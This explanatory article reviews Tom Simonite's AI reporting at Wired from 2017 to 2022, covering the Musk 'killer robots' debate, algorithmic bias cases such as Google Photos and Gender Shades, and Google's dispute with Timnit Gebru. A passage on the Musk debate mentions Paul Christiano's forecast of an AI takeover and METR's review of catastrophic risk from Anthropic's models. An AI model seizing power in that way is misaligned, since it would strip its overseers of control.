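# Tom Simonite's reporting on artificial intelligence at Wired, 2017 to 2022

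## Who is Tom Simonite, and how did he explain AI to Wired's readers?

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist and editor who covered artificial intelligence (AI) as a senior writer at Wired, an American technology magazine, from June 2017 until July 2022. He wrote explainers for general readers, reported on bias in AI products, and regularly covered what the big companies' laboratories were building. He also wrote an inside account of the researcher Timnit Gebru's exit from Google. He moved from writing to editing about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he did this reporting before most people had tried a chatbot like it. This account of his Wired articles relies on other people's descriptions of them.

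Simonite comes from a small English market town. He studied natural sciences at Cambridge and science communication at Imperial College London, then spent five years writing and editing technology news at the British weekly New Scientist. He next became San Francisco bureau chief of MIT Technology Review, where AI was already a good part of his work. His old staff profile there, *Tom Simonite*, lists ten of his stories from May and June 2017. Four of the headlines mention AI, on subjects ranging from Google's spreadsheets to the end of Moore's Law, the long trend towards denser computer chips. Others deal with quantum computing and blockchains.

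Tom Simonite joined Wired in June 2017 and moved to editing business stories in July 2022, according to Chris Roush's *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired* (2022). That makes about five years of AI reporting, although the Pulitzer Center's short biography, *Tom Simonite*, gives the figure as six. As an editor, he led Wired's team on Silicon Valley and launched the magazine's AI newsletter, Fast Forward. The Washington Post hired him as its tech companies editor in June 2024. In the announcement, which Roush printed in *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor* (2024), the Post's editors picked out two of his AI stories from Wired, the Gebru feature and one about how a video game's players took a text-generating program in a disturbing direction. Their praise is evidence that other editors admired the stories, but not that the stories were accurate. According to the announcement,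 he also helped design the Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series, a programme that aims to train 1,000 journalists to cover AI, with priority for the Global South and other underrepresented communities.

### The technology he had to explain

AI has no generally accepted definition. The paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* defines it as whatever people generally consider to be AI. When Simonite was reporting, that mostly meant machine learning, or building software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

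Such software differs from ordinary software because it learns. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* points out that a calculator or a phone app can do things people associate with intelligence, but neither changes in response to data. The paper concedes that "learning" may sound too human a word for a machine, but defends it in a minimal sense, as change in response to information about the environment, which also happens in an immune system.

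Suppose a company wants software that labels photographs. Its engineers collect a great many photographs and label each one correctly. These examples are the training data. The software starts with many adjustable numbers, which at first produce more or less random labels. A training procedure compares each label the software produces with the correct one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the software labels dogs as dogs, though nobody programmed in a description of a dog. The engineers then test it on photographs that were not used in training and count how many it labels correctly.

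The Columbia Journalism Review takes reporters through this sequence and advises them to question the training data. This kind of software learns patterns from its examples, so if the photographs show few people from some group, it will probably do worse on that group. This is one source of algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how a system treats or represents groups of people. Simonite later ran a test of Google Photos that concerned a failure of this sort.

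A good test score can also mislead, because it measures success on examples the developers chose, which may not resemble the job a company advertises. The Review describes claims that software could spot suicidal thoughts on social media. Experts told reporters that nobody can reliably predict such thoughts from a single post.

A large language model is a machine-learning system that learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. The training works much as it does for photographs, except that nobody needs to attach labels, because the correct answers are already in the text. The procedure hides the next word, the model guesses it, and the procedure adjusts the model's numbers according to how far off the guess was. To write, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The basic procedure doesn't reward truth as such. A model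 trained on a lot of accurate prose will often produce accurate prose, but it will also have absorbed the errors and ugliness in its training data. Washburn University's *Artificial Intelligence*, a library guide for students, describes the output as mimicking human-generated information "with varying accuracy". Both AI stories that the Post's editors singled out involve systems of this type.

Simonite explained the basics of AI to newcomers in *The Wired Guide to Artificial Intelligence*. Independent accounts provide little information about the guide, including how widely teachers or scholars used it. It is separate from Matt Burgess's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a 208-page paperback by another Wired journalist in a series the publisher calls "WIRED guides".

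In the AI Health Podcast's *A 5-Minute Explanation*, he also talked about his writing process and the difficulty of keeping the public informed about AI and health. Press habits are part of the difficulty. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that research suggests industry sources tend to lead the reporting and journalists often take claims at face value. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru and later became chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Columbia Journalism Review that inaccurate headlines influence lawmakers, and that she and others then have to try to repair the damage.

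### Killer robots and "our real AI problems"

Nielsen and Mitchell were thinking mainly of exaggeration that helps sell products. In July 2017, about a month into the job, Simonite took on another kind. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had been warning that AI could destroy humanity. Simonite replied with an article headlined *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, according to a press notice from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

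The notice reproduces one short passage, in which Simonite recalls that in 2014 Musk likened work on AI to "summoning the demon". Simonite adds that Musk keeps raising science-fiction scenarios despite his very direct exposure to some of AI's near-term questions. He then quotes Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington, as saying that such talk is always interesting coming from Musk, since somebody has already died in one of Musk's self-driving cars.

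The jibe contains an argument that a death on the road raises questions somebody has to answer now, starting with who is responsible for what the car did. Simonite does not say in the passage which other problems he counted as the real ones, or whether he thought Musk's fears were false or merely premature.

A Harvard reading group made a calmer version of the case that autumn. The organisers' outline, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), opens with the warnings of Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, but argues that, whether or not they are right, the spread of complex autonomous systems "raises pressing questions now". The organisers chose two areas, self-driving cars and the risk scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. They asked who is responsible for what an autonomous system does, and when and how governments should regulate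 it.

This version is a weak claim, since it can be true even if extinction is a serious possibility. The word "distracts" in Simonite's headline makes the claim stronger, because it implies that worry about the distant danger takes up attention the nearer one needs, and that the distant danger does not deserve as much attention as it gets.

Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, argues for the first of these claims in *Apocalyptomania*. He writes that while people obsess about an AI apocalypse, they neglect autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and intrusive surveillance, where their "intelligence and moral energies" would do more good. This is plausible for front pages and legislators' schedules, where one subject does push out another, but less obvious for research. A computer scientist who studies how to control very capable systems usually isn't taking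 time away from a criminal justice specialist who studies risk scores, though the two may compete for grants.

Calo defended the second claim most bluntly. In August 2017 Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea, and The Irish Times (2017) contrasted his view with an essay by Calo, who wrote that nothing in the current literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. Calo thought this explained why talk of an apocalypse came almost exclusively from people with no formal training in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

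The point about training is the weaker half of the argument. It invites readers to discount a warning because of who gives it, and it is weaker still once trained researchers give the same warning. There were already signs of unease inside the field. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Matthew Rahtz (2017) wrote that he had come to AI two years earlier "unequivocally excited" but had since developed a persistent discomfort, which he traced to economists, philosophers and the mass media. That fits Calo's observation about where the worry started, but by then someone working on the technology itself, in Zürich, shared it.

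Calo's point about capability is much better, since software far less capable than a mouse is unlikely to conquer the world. But as an argument about priorities, it also needs a premise about how fast AI will improve, because the literature in 2017 doesn't settle what researchers will publish ten years later.

### The case for attending to both

A commentary that Fortune (2017) published the day after the Irish Times piece accepted the point about capability but drew a different conclusion. It argued that a nuclear conflict with North Korea would kill millions and that AI would do nothing worse in the short term, because the technology was neither advanced enough nor sufficiently embedded in society. The long-term outlook was "less clear", since the technology was developing fast, and its risks with it. On this view, the ranking of dangers depends on how capable AI is and how much people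 have handed over to it. Both can change, so putting present harms first may be right in one year and wrong a few years later.

The comparison with North Korea leaves out lead time. If learning to control a very capable system takes longer than building one, people who wait until the danger is plain will start too late. The work needed for present and future systems also partly overlaps. Harvard's questions about responsibility and regulation apply to a car that misreads a junction, and they would apply with more force to a system that could do far greater damage. Rules requiring companies to test their products and report accidents would be useful in either case.

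"Killer robots" is an awkward phrase for this argument because it covers two different things. One is Musk's fear that machines would get the better of humanity as a whole. The other is an armed robot that finds its targets by facial recognition, which is much more ordinary engineering and which the Fortune commentary described as "just around the corner". Howard lists autonomous weapons among the present-day problems that talk of an apocalypse distracts from.

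Simonite took military AI seriously. On 19 July 2017, the same month as the Musk article, Wired ran his *AI Could Revolutionize War as Much as Nukes*, which the reference publisher H.W. Wilson later reprinted in an anthology chapter on AI in the military. Given that comparison, he presumably did not think the dangers of AI were small. He seems to have disagreed with Musk more about which dangers deserved the headlines, though two titles and a short passage are thin evidence for his general view.

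A version of Calo's argument from capability was still in use nine years later. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's assessment of its own systems and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards. Calo could treat the limits as a fact about the whole field, whereas METR's conclusion holds only for as long as the limits do.

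The argument that people who warn about AI lack credentials has held up less well. In November 2026 Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Calo's objection that Musk lacks training in the field doesn't apply to Christiano. His warning is still a forecast, and METR's finding about one company's models gives some reason to doubt that the danger had already arrived.

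Simonite's ranking seems defensible for July 2017, because a person had died in one of Musk's cars and, on Calo's reading of the research, no system came near the intelligence of an animal. The claim that the larger fear was a distraction has held up less well. Nine years is not long to prepare for something that large, and the people who began early were probably not wasting their time.

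## What did he report about bias in AI, and have the findings held up?

Simonite covered bias as one of AI's present-day problems, and most of the findings he reported have held up. Wired collected its own data in two cases, by testing Google Photos and by counting women in AI research. Its stories on image software and kidney disease reported other people's research, so their findings hold up only if that research was right.

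### Gorillas in Google Photos

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015 with software that labelled the people, places and objects in a user's pictures. That summer Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, tweeted that the app kept labelling him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised, and an executive said the app would stop using the label while the company worked on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google attributed the mistake to having too few photos of Black people in its training data.

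Wired tested the app with more than 40,000 images of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, according to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018). Google confirmed to the magazine that it had removed those terms from searches and tags because of the 2015 incident. The app could still find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, according to another account in the AI Incident Database (2018), and it also identified capuchin and colobus monkeys correctly. Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, Google's image recognition service for businesses, still recognised gorillas, so the company had capable software and had chosen to block certain terms in a consumer product.

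Blocking a word hides a classifier's mistake without fixing it. A classifier is software that sorts things into categories. An image classifier typically gives each possible label a score and shows the labels that score high enough. A block acts after the scoring, so if a photograph of a Black man scores highly for "gorilla", it still will, but the app won't show that label. The same confusion can appear under a word that nobody blocked, or in another product without the block. To fix the classifier, engineers would have to retrain it with more photographs of dark-skinned people.

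There is some evidence that such faults appear under other words. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reported that an iPhone had filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". But the phone labelled images erratically, and had also filed pictures of a white colleague's children that way. The Markup described a similar patch in Google's search engine. Pornographic sites disappeared from the results for "Black girls" after the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble criticised them in 2012, but its reporters later concluded that Google hadn't fixed the underlying problem.

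The New York Times repeated Wired's test of Google Photos in 2023 with a much smaller collection of 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It also no longer found baboons or orangutans, so Google seems to have widened the block after Wired's test. Apple's app behaved similarly, returning results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals and Amazon Photos labelled them too broadly, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software*.

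The retest doesn't establish PetaPixel's conclusion that Google had not fixed anything, because outsiders can't see whether the classifier has improved while the block is on. Google's spokesman said the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". That is reasonable for a photo album, because few users need to search for gorillas, and even a much better classifier that made this mistake once in a million photographs of people would produce a thousand insulting labels in a billion. But it is an argument for keeping the block indefinitely, whereas in 2015 Google had promised to work on the recognition itself.

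Wired's finding was right in 2018 and still right five years later, but there is little evidence from after 2023. The Museum of Failure's *Google Photos*, an undated exhibit page, says the block is still in place "nearly a decade later" but describes no test. It is uncertain whether the finding describes the app in 2026.

### Counting the women in AI research

Also in 2018, Wired and Element AI, a company that made business software, counted the men and women who had contributed to three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Women made up 12%. Wired separately estimated that women were 10% of Google's machine-learning workforce and 15% of Facebook's AI researchers. Both companies later said the true numbers were higher but, according to *AI's Gender Imbalance*, gave no further information.

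The objection may have been correct. Much of the research on this subject relies on software that infers gender from names, which is inaccurate for some groups. Synced Review, a China-based publication that compiled such studies, left out Chinese companies and institutions because Chinese names indicate gender less reliably. Outsiders estimating a company's staff also face the problem of deciding who counts as an AI researcher. Google and Facebook could have settled the matter by publishing their own figures.

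Other counts from the period make Wired's conference figure of 12% look about right. Researchers at Nesta, a British research foundation, found that women were 12% of AI paper authors on a large preprint site in 2015, a lower share than in 2009. Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI's Rise Exposes Gaping Gender Gap* quotes an Element AI estimate that women were 13% of the American AI workforce. In 2019 Element AI reviewed 21 conferences and found 18%, but the rise from Wired's figure is weak evidence of progress because the company had added 18 conferences to the sample. In the same year Stanford's AI Index reported that women were 20% of academic AI staff and the same share of new hires and new PhDs, so their share of staff was unlikely to rise soon.

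The company estimates are less reliable, but they were soon repeated without their caveats. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) states in its summary that women "comprise only 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google", without mentioning the companies' objection there.

None of these numbers measures algorithmic bias, and a team's makeup doesn't determine whether its software is fair. The usual argument for more varied teams is that they notice more problems. Alciné, a Black user, found within months what Google's own checks had missed, which fits that argument, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

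### How software can exaggerate its training data

In 2017 Simonite reported on image software that linked kitchens with women. Independent accounts do not establish which research he drew on, but a study from that July measured a link of this kind. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined two large collections of labelled photographs used to train image software, to find out whether the software merely copied an imbalance in its examples or made it worse.

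For an activity such as cooking, the researchers divided the number of pictures in which the cook was a man by the number in which the cook was a man or a woman. They calculated this share for the training data, then for the labels that the trained software gave to new pictures of the same sort. If women were already the majority and their share grew, the software had amplified the bias. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training data but 16% in the software's labels.

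A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 67 women and 33 men are pictured cooking, and in half the pictures of each the person's gender is hard to make out. The software labels the clear pictures correctly. It labels everyone in the unclear pictures a woman, because most cooks in its training data were women. As a result, it labels only 16 or 17 people as men, about half the real number. Nobody told the software to prefer women. Guessing the majority gets more of the unclear pictures right, but every mistake is a man labelled as a woman.

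Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half the activities showed any. The average was 7.2 points where the training data were already at least 70% one gender. In the second collection, which concerned objects, it was 3.6 points. Knives, forks and spoons already appeared disproportionately with women, and that association grew stronger, as did the association of keyboards and computer mice with men.

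Zhao and colleagues also tried correcting the software's answers without retraining it. Their procedure checked the labels for a whole batch of pictures, penalised those that pushed an activity's gender ratio more than five points from the ratio in the training data, and labelled the batch again, for up to 100 rounds. This cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects with almost no loss of accuracy. But men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Even a perfect correction would have raised it only to 33%, the share in the training data, because the method was designed to match that data.

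Later work has confirmed that amplification happens and shown that it varies a good deal. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) separates two errors that earlier measures of bias in image captions had combined. Software may wrongly infer a woman from the presence of a knife, or a knife from the presence of a woman. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that a basic model for creating pictures roughly matched the gender balance of its training data, while versions with more layers exaggerated it. A developer therefore can't get a chosen balance just by using training examples with that balance. According to *Position* (2026), no current training method achieves the chosen balance.

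Commercial image generators differ too. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared their pictures of people at work with labour statistics. One generator, Gen-4, exaggerated the imbalance in American jobs by about 44%, while two others, Nova Canvas and Titan, reduced it. The baseline was the real workforce, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the bias was already in the training data.

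Newer versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have not reliably been less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions, generating 100 pictures for each occupation with each version. Women are 48% of American scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. On average, women's share of the pictures was about 27 percentage points below their real share in the two oldest versions, 31 points below in the next and 20 below in the newest.

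The direction of the error had changed as well. In the 2017 study, the software strengthened the link between women and activities already associated with them. In the Stable Diffusion pictures, women were underrepresented in almost every occupation, and the shortfall was larger in those the researchers classed as female. That looks more like a general tendency to produce pictures of men than an exaggerated stereotype. The 2017 warning that software can make an imbalance worse still holds, but the link it found between women and kitchens would be a poor guide to what a later image generator does.

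### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, wrote the standard study of software that works worse for some groups than for others. Gebru was later the subject of Simonite's feature about Google. Independent accounts do not show how he covered the study.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the people in one collection of faces used for such tests, and 86% in another, had lighter skin. Software could score well on either and still fail many darker-skinned people. So they assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, and they counted types one to three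 as lighter and four to six as darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software mislabelled.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
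| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden most of these differences. Microsoft's software was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin tone alone would also have hidden some of the differences, since Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

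The photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which could have explained the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its photographs were consistent and its parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

The cause of the accuracy gap is less certain than its existence. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues confirmed that such software did worst on darker-skinned women. But when they changed only the skin colour in the images, they found that skin type did not drive the errors. Hair length didn't either, while make-up on the lips and eyes strongly predicted a "female" label. Most of these researchers worked at IBM, which had a reason to welcome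 a subtler explanation, but Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves suggested that skin colour might be a proxy for facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. In a repeat test in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the outside test, because it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Amazon's software, which the first study had not examined, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

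The companies did better than Google did with the gorillas, because they changed how the software performed instead of hiding one of its answers. But the improvement applies to one task and one set of photographs. Face recognition, which tries to identify whose face it is, can fail even when that task is done well, and its errors can have worse consequences, such as a wrongful arrest. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that in US government tests published in 2019, the rate of false matches differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

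### The kidney formula

In October 2020, Simonite (2020) reported on a study of a formula that helps decide who can join the queue for a kidney transplant. The study covered about 57,000 people with kidney disease in the Boston area. The formula isn't machine learning, and it was biased because its designers deliberately included race, not because of training data.

Doctors usually score kidney function from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A lower score means sicker kidneys, and in the United States a patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the score falls below 20. Black patients have higher creatinine on average, which the scoring formula's designers attributed partly to differences in muscle mass, so the formula raised their scores. The increase was about 16 to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted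 Black kidney candidates*. If a patient who wasn't Black scored 18, they could start to build up waiting time, but a Black patient with the same blood test result would score about 21 after a 16% increase and have to wait until the disease got worse.

The study covered 2,225 African American patients, and the adjustment affected how 743 of them (33.4%) were classified, according to I.M. Matters (2020), a publication of the American College of Physicians. Input's *Racist algorithms are blocking kidney transplants to Black patients*, which drew on Wired's report, inaccurately applied the figure to Black patients on the transplant list. The researchers had used a register of people with kidney disease, most of whom would not have been close to needing a transplant.

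The number shows how much the adjustment mattered, but not whether the adjusted or unadjusted score was more accurate. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argued that the old formula was fairer because it led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function. He also warned that the replacement would cancel the kidney disease diagnoses of 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults.

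That is a serious objection to the new formula, but the old one could be right on average and still wrong for individual patients. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* points out that an adjustment for muscle mass may not suit every Black patient, particularly one who is frail from kidney disease. The adjustment also depends on whether patients report their own race or a clinician assumes it. A patient near the threshold could lose months or years on the transplant waiting list because the adjustment didn't fit them.

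American medicine has since dropped the adjustment. Two national kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020, which recommended a formula without race. From 27 July 2022 the national transplant network required hospitals to use race-neutral calculations, according to UNOS's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. In January 2023 it began requiring them to restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost. There is no sign that Wired's article caused any of this, and the medical debate began before it appeared.

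The first patients whose records hospitals corrected got back a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 506 people with corrected times had received a kidney by July 2023, according to UNOS's *Median of 1.7 years of waiting time awarded to Black kidney candidates*. The longer-term effect is less clear. BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* describes a study that associated the 2023 policy with higher transplant rates among Black patients, but rates are declining, according to a ConsultantLive headline. Both could be true if the returned time moved a group of patients to the front of the queue at once and the effect then faded.

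## What did he report about Google's dispute with its AI ethics researchers?

Gebru joined Google in 2018, the year she and Buolamwini published their study of face-analysis software, and led the company's Ethical AI team with Mitchell. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google says she resigned, and she says it fired her. Wired published Simonite's long feature about the dispute in June 2021.

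When Gebru arrived, technology companies were busy publishing ethical principles for AI. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green (2021) cites a study of 36 prominent sets of principles, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Google, Microsoft and IBM all issued principles, such as "AI should be socially beneficial". In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was developing software to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense's Project Maven. Green argues that ethical principles for AI tend to be vague and lack enforcement, and let a company look ethical without changing much. An in-house ethics team is a harder test of a company's intentions than a set of principles, because its members may write something their employer dislikes.

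### The order to withdraw the paper

In 2020 Gebru and four Google colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's graduate students. Google requires its staff to put papers through an internal review before publication. Two emails differ on what went wrong at this stage. Both appear in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

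Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks. Someone then approved it, and the authors submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. A team from several departments later decided that it fell short of Google's standard.

Gebru had described the same period to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. In two months the policy staff did nothing except ask for updates. Then, one afternoon in November, a meeting appeared in her calendar with about two and a half hours' notice. Her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Her manager could read her a confidential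 document containing the criticisms, but she was not allowed to know who wrote it. She sent a detailed response and, by her account, nobody engaged with it.

These accounts may both be true, because Gebru could have consulted widely and still given the formal reviewers only a day. Dean did not say who had approved the paper so quickly.

Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She refused to do either without a discussion. She wrote to Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, and offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made the process more open for future research. Otherwise, she would agree on a date to leave after a suitable interval. Dean told staff that she had demanded the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and their exact feedback.

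Her message to the mailing list was angrier and mostly about diversity. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about it, because leaders faced no consequences for missing their goals. Her part of the company seemed to have hired only about 14% women that year. She suggested seeking outside pressure, such as from Congress.

On 2 December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation. It said she would leave immediately because parts of her message to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020).

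Google's account explains why Gebru would probably have left eventually, but not why she left on 2 December. She had offered to agree on a date. Google chose one without her and cited her conduct as the reason, which is how an employer dismisses someone. "Fired" is therefore the more accurate word, although her offer had given Google an opportunity to end her employment.

### What the paper argued

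In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. Google's BERT had 340 million adjustable parameters in 2019, and the company's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion two years later. The researchers used earlier studies, rather than new experiments, to argue against relying on size to improve models.

Bender and her colleagues began with the carbon emissions from training language models. They cited a study estimating that training one model, while software searched automatically for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They also objected that the harm could fall on people the models don't serve. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to the sea, yet nobody was building models on this scale for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

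Bender and colleagues also argued that more web text isn't necessarily more representative. OpenAI collected the data for GPT-2, an earlier model, by following links that people had posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of the site's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data can narrow it further. One large collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost much of what LGBTQ people had written for one another. The researchers proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document, because nobody can trace a bias to its source in undocumented data.

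"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. The word "stochastic" in the title means governed by chance. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to there being a person behind the words, so mistakes in fluent text are easy to miss. Israeli police, for example, arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew.

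The claim about meaning has held up least well. Researchers later trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match. This is hard to explain if the model merely stitches sequences together. But most of the other warnings don't depend on that claim, because a model that understood English could still absorb the prejudices of Reddit's users and consume a lot of electricity.

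### Did the paper ignore relevant research?

Dean objected that the authors discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency. He also said they raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it.

The published paper covers efficiency fairly well. It describes several methods of shrinking models and notes that some of the smaller versions match or beat the original BERT. One smaller version, DistilBERT, has about a fifth as many parameters. The paper also discusses tools for measuring energy use. However, this is not the version Google reviewed. It cites work from January 2021, so the authors were still revising it after Gebru had gone, and they may have added some of the efficiency research because of Dean's complaint.

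He had some reason to complain about the numbers. The 284 tonnes came from an automated search through many designs, which uses far more energy than training one model. The same study estimated that training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America. But the computing used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and efficiency gains would have to be enormous to offset that growth.

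Dean's complaint holds up better on bias. Bender and her colleagues wrote a lot about detecting bias and choosing better training data, but little about techniques for reducing bias in an existing model. They knew of such techniques, since Mitchell had helped to develop one in 2018. According to ENN's *Large computer language models carry environmental social risks*, Bender called the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks, and the omission matters by that standard.

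Reviewers often find gaps in a paper's citations, and the usual remedy is to add the missing work. Gebru asked what she could change. Dean's objections would have justified a request for revisions, but they don't explain why Google ordered her to retract the paper within about a week and wouldn't tell her who had criticised it.

Some people suspected a commercial reason. Kahn (2020) pointed out in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* that Google used BERT in its search engine and had optimised it for processors available only to its cloud customers. Yet OpenAI had a bigger stake in the technology, since a language model was its only commercial product, and it had discussed some of the same problems in its own paper on GPT-3, which won an award at the NeurIPS conference. Google therefore had little to gain by suppressing criticisms that a competitor had already published. A commercial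 motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

### The protest and Mitchell's dismissal

By 9 December more than 5,300 people, over 2,200 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter of protest, according to Kahn. About 2,700 employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters eventually signed. Nine members of Congress asked Google to explain itself.

The story also got a lot of press attention. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) analysed 2020 coverage of AI ethics in 60,000 English-language news sources and more than 500,000 blogs. Gebru's dismissal accounted for 3.5% of that coverage, second only to the European Commission's white paper on AI, at 5.9%, even though the Gebru story broke in December, months after the white paper came out.

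Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to investigate and wrote to staff that the company had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru replied that he seemed sorry about how things had turned out but not about what Google had done to her.

Mitchell started looking for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021 she used a script to search her work account and download emails that allegedly documented discrimination. An automated system locked the account. Google said she had taken thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts, and it dismissed her in February after a five-week investigation.

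Many employers would fire someone for sending files outside the company, so Mitchell's case is weaker evidence than Gebru's that Google punished criticism. But Mitchell had also spoken up about censorship of research at Google, and the company's stated reason for firing her doesn't rule out that this counted against her.

When the investigation into Gebru's exit ended, Dean announced changes to how Google reviewed papers on "sensitive" topics before publication and how it handled some departures. The company would also report on its diversity goals every quarter to the board of Alphabet, its parent company. Gebru had complained about both the review process and the lack of accountability for diversity, so the changes partly addressed both complaints. Whether the new review was fairer to authors would depend on whether they could see and answer the criticisms.

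### What Simonite's feature added

Much of this was public by 8 June 2021, when Wired published Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, but he added an account of the months before the quarrel. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted several passages in *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the group blog Language Log. They describe how Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of the new language models. Bender hadn't, and the two decided to collaborate. Mitchell thought the project worthwhile but expected people to find it boring. An academic who saw the submitted paper called it "middle of the road".

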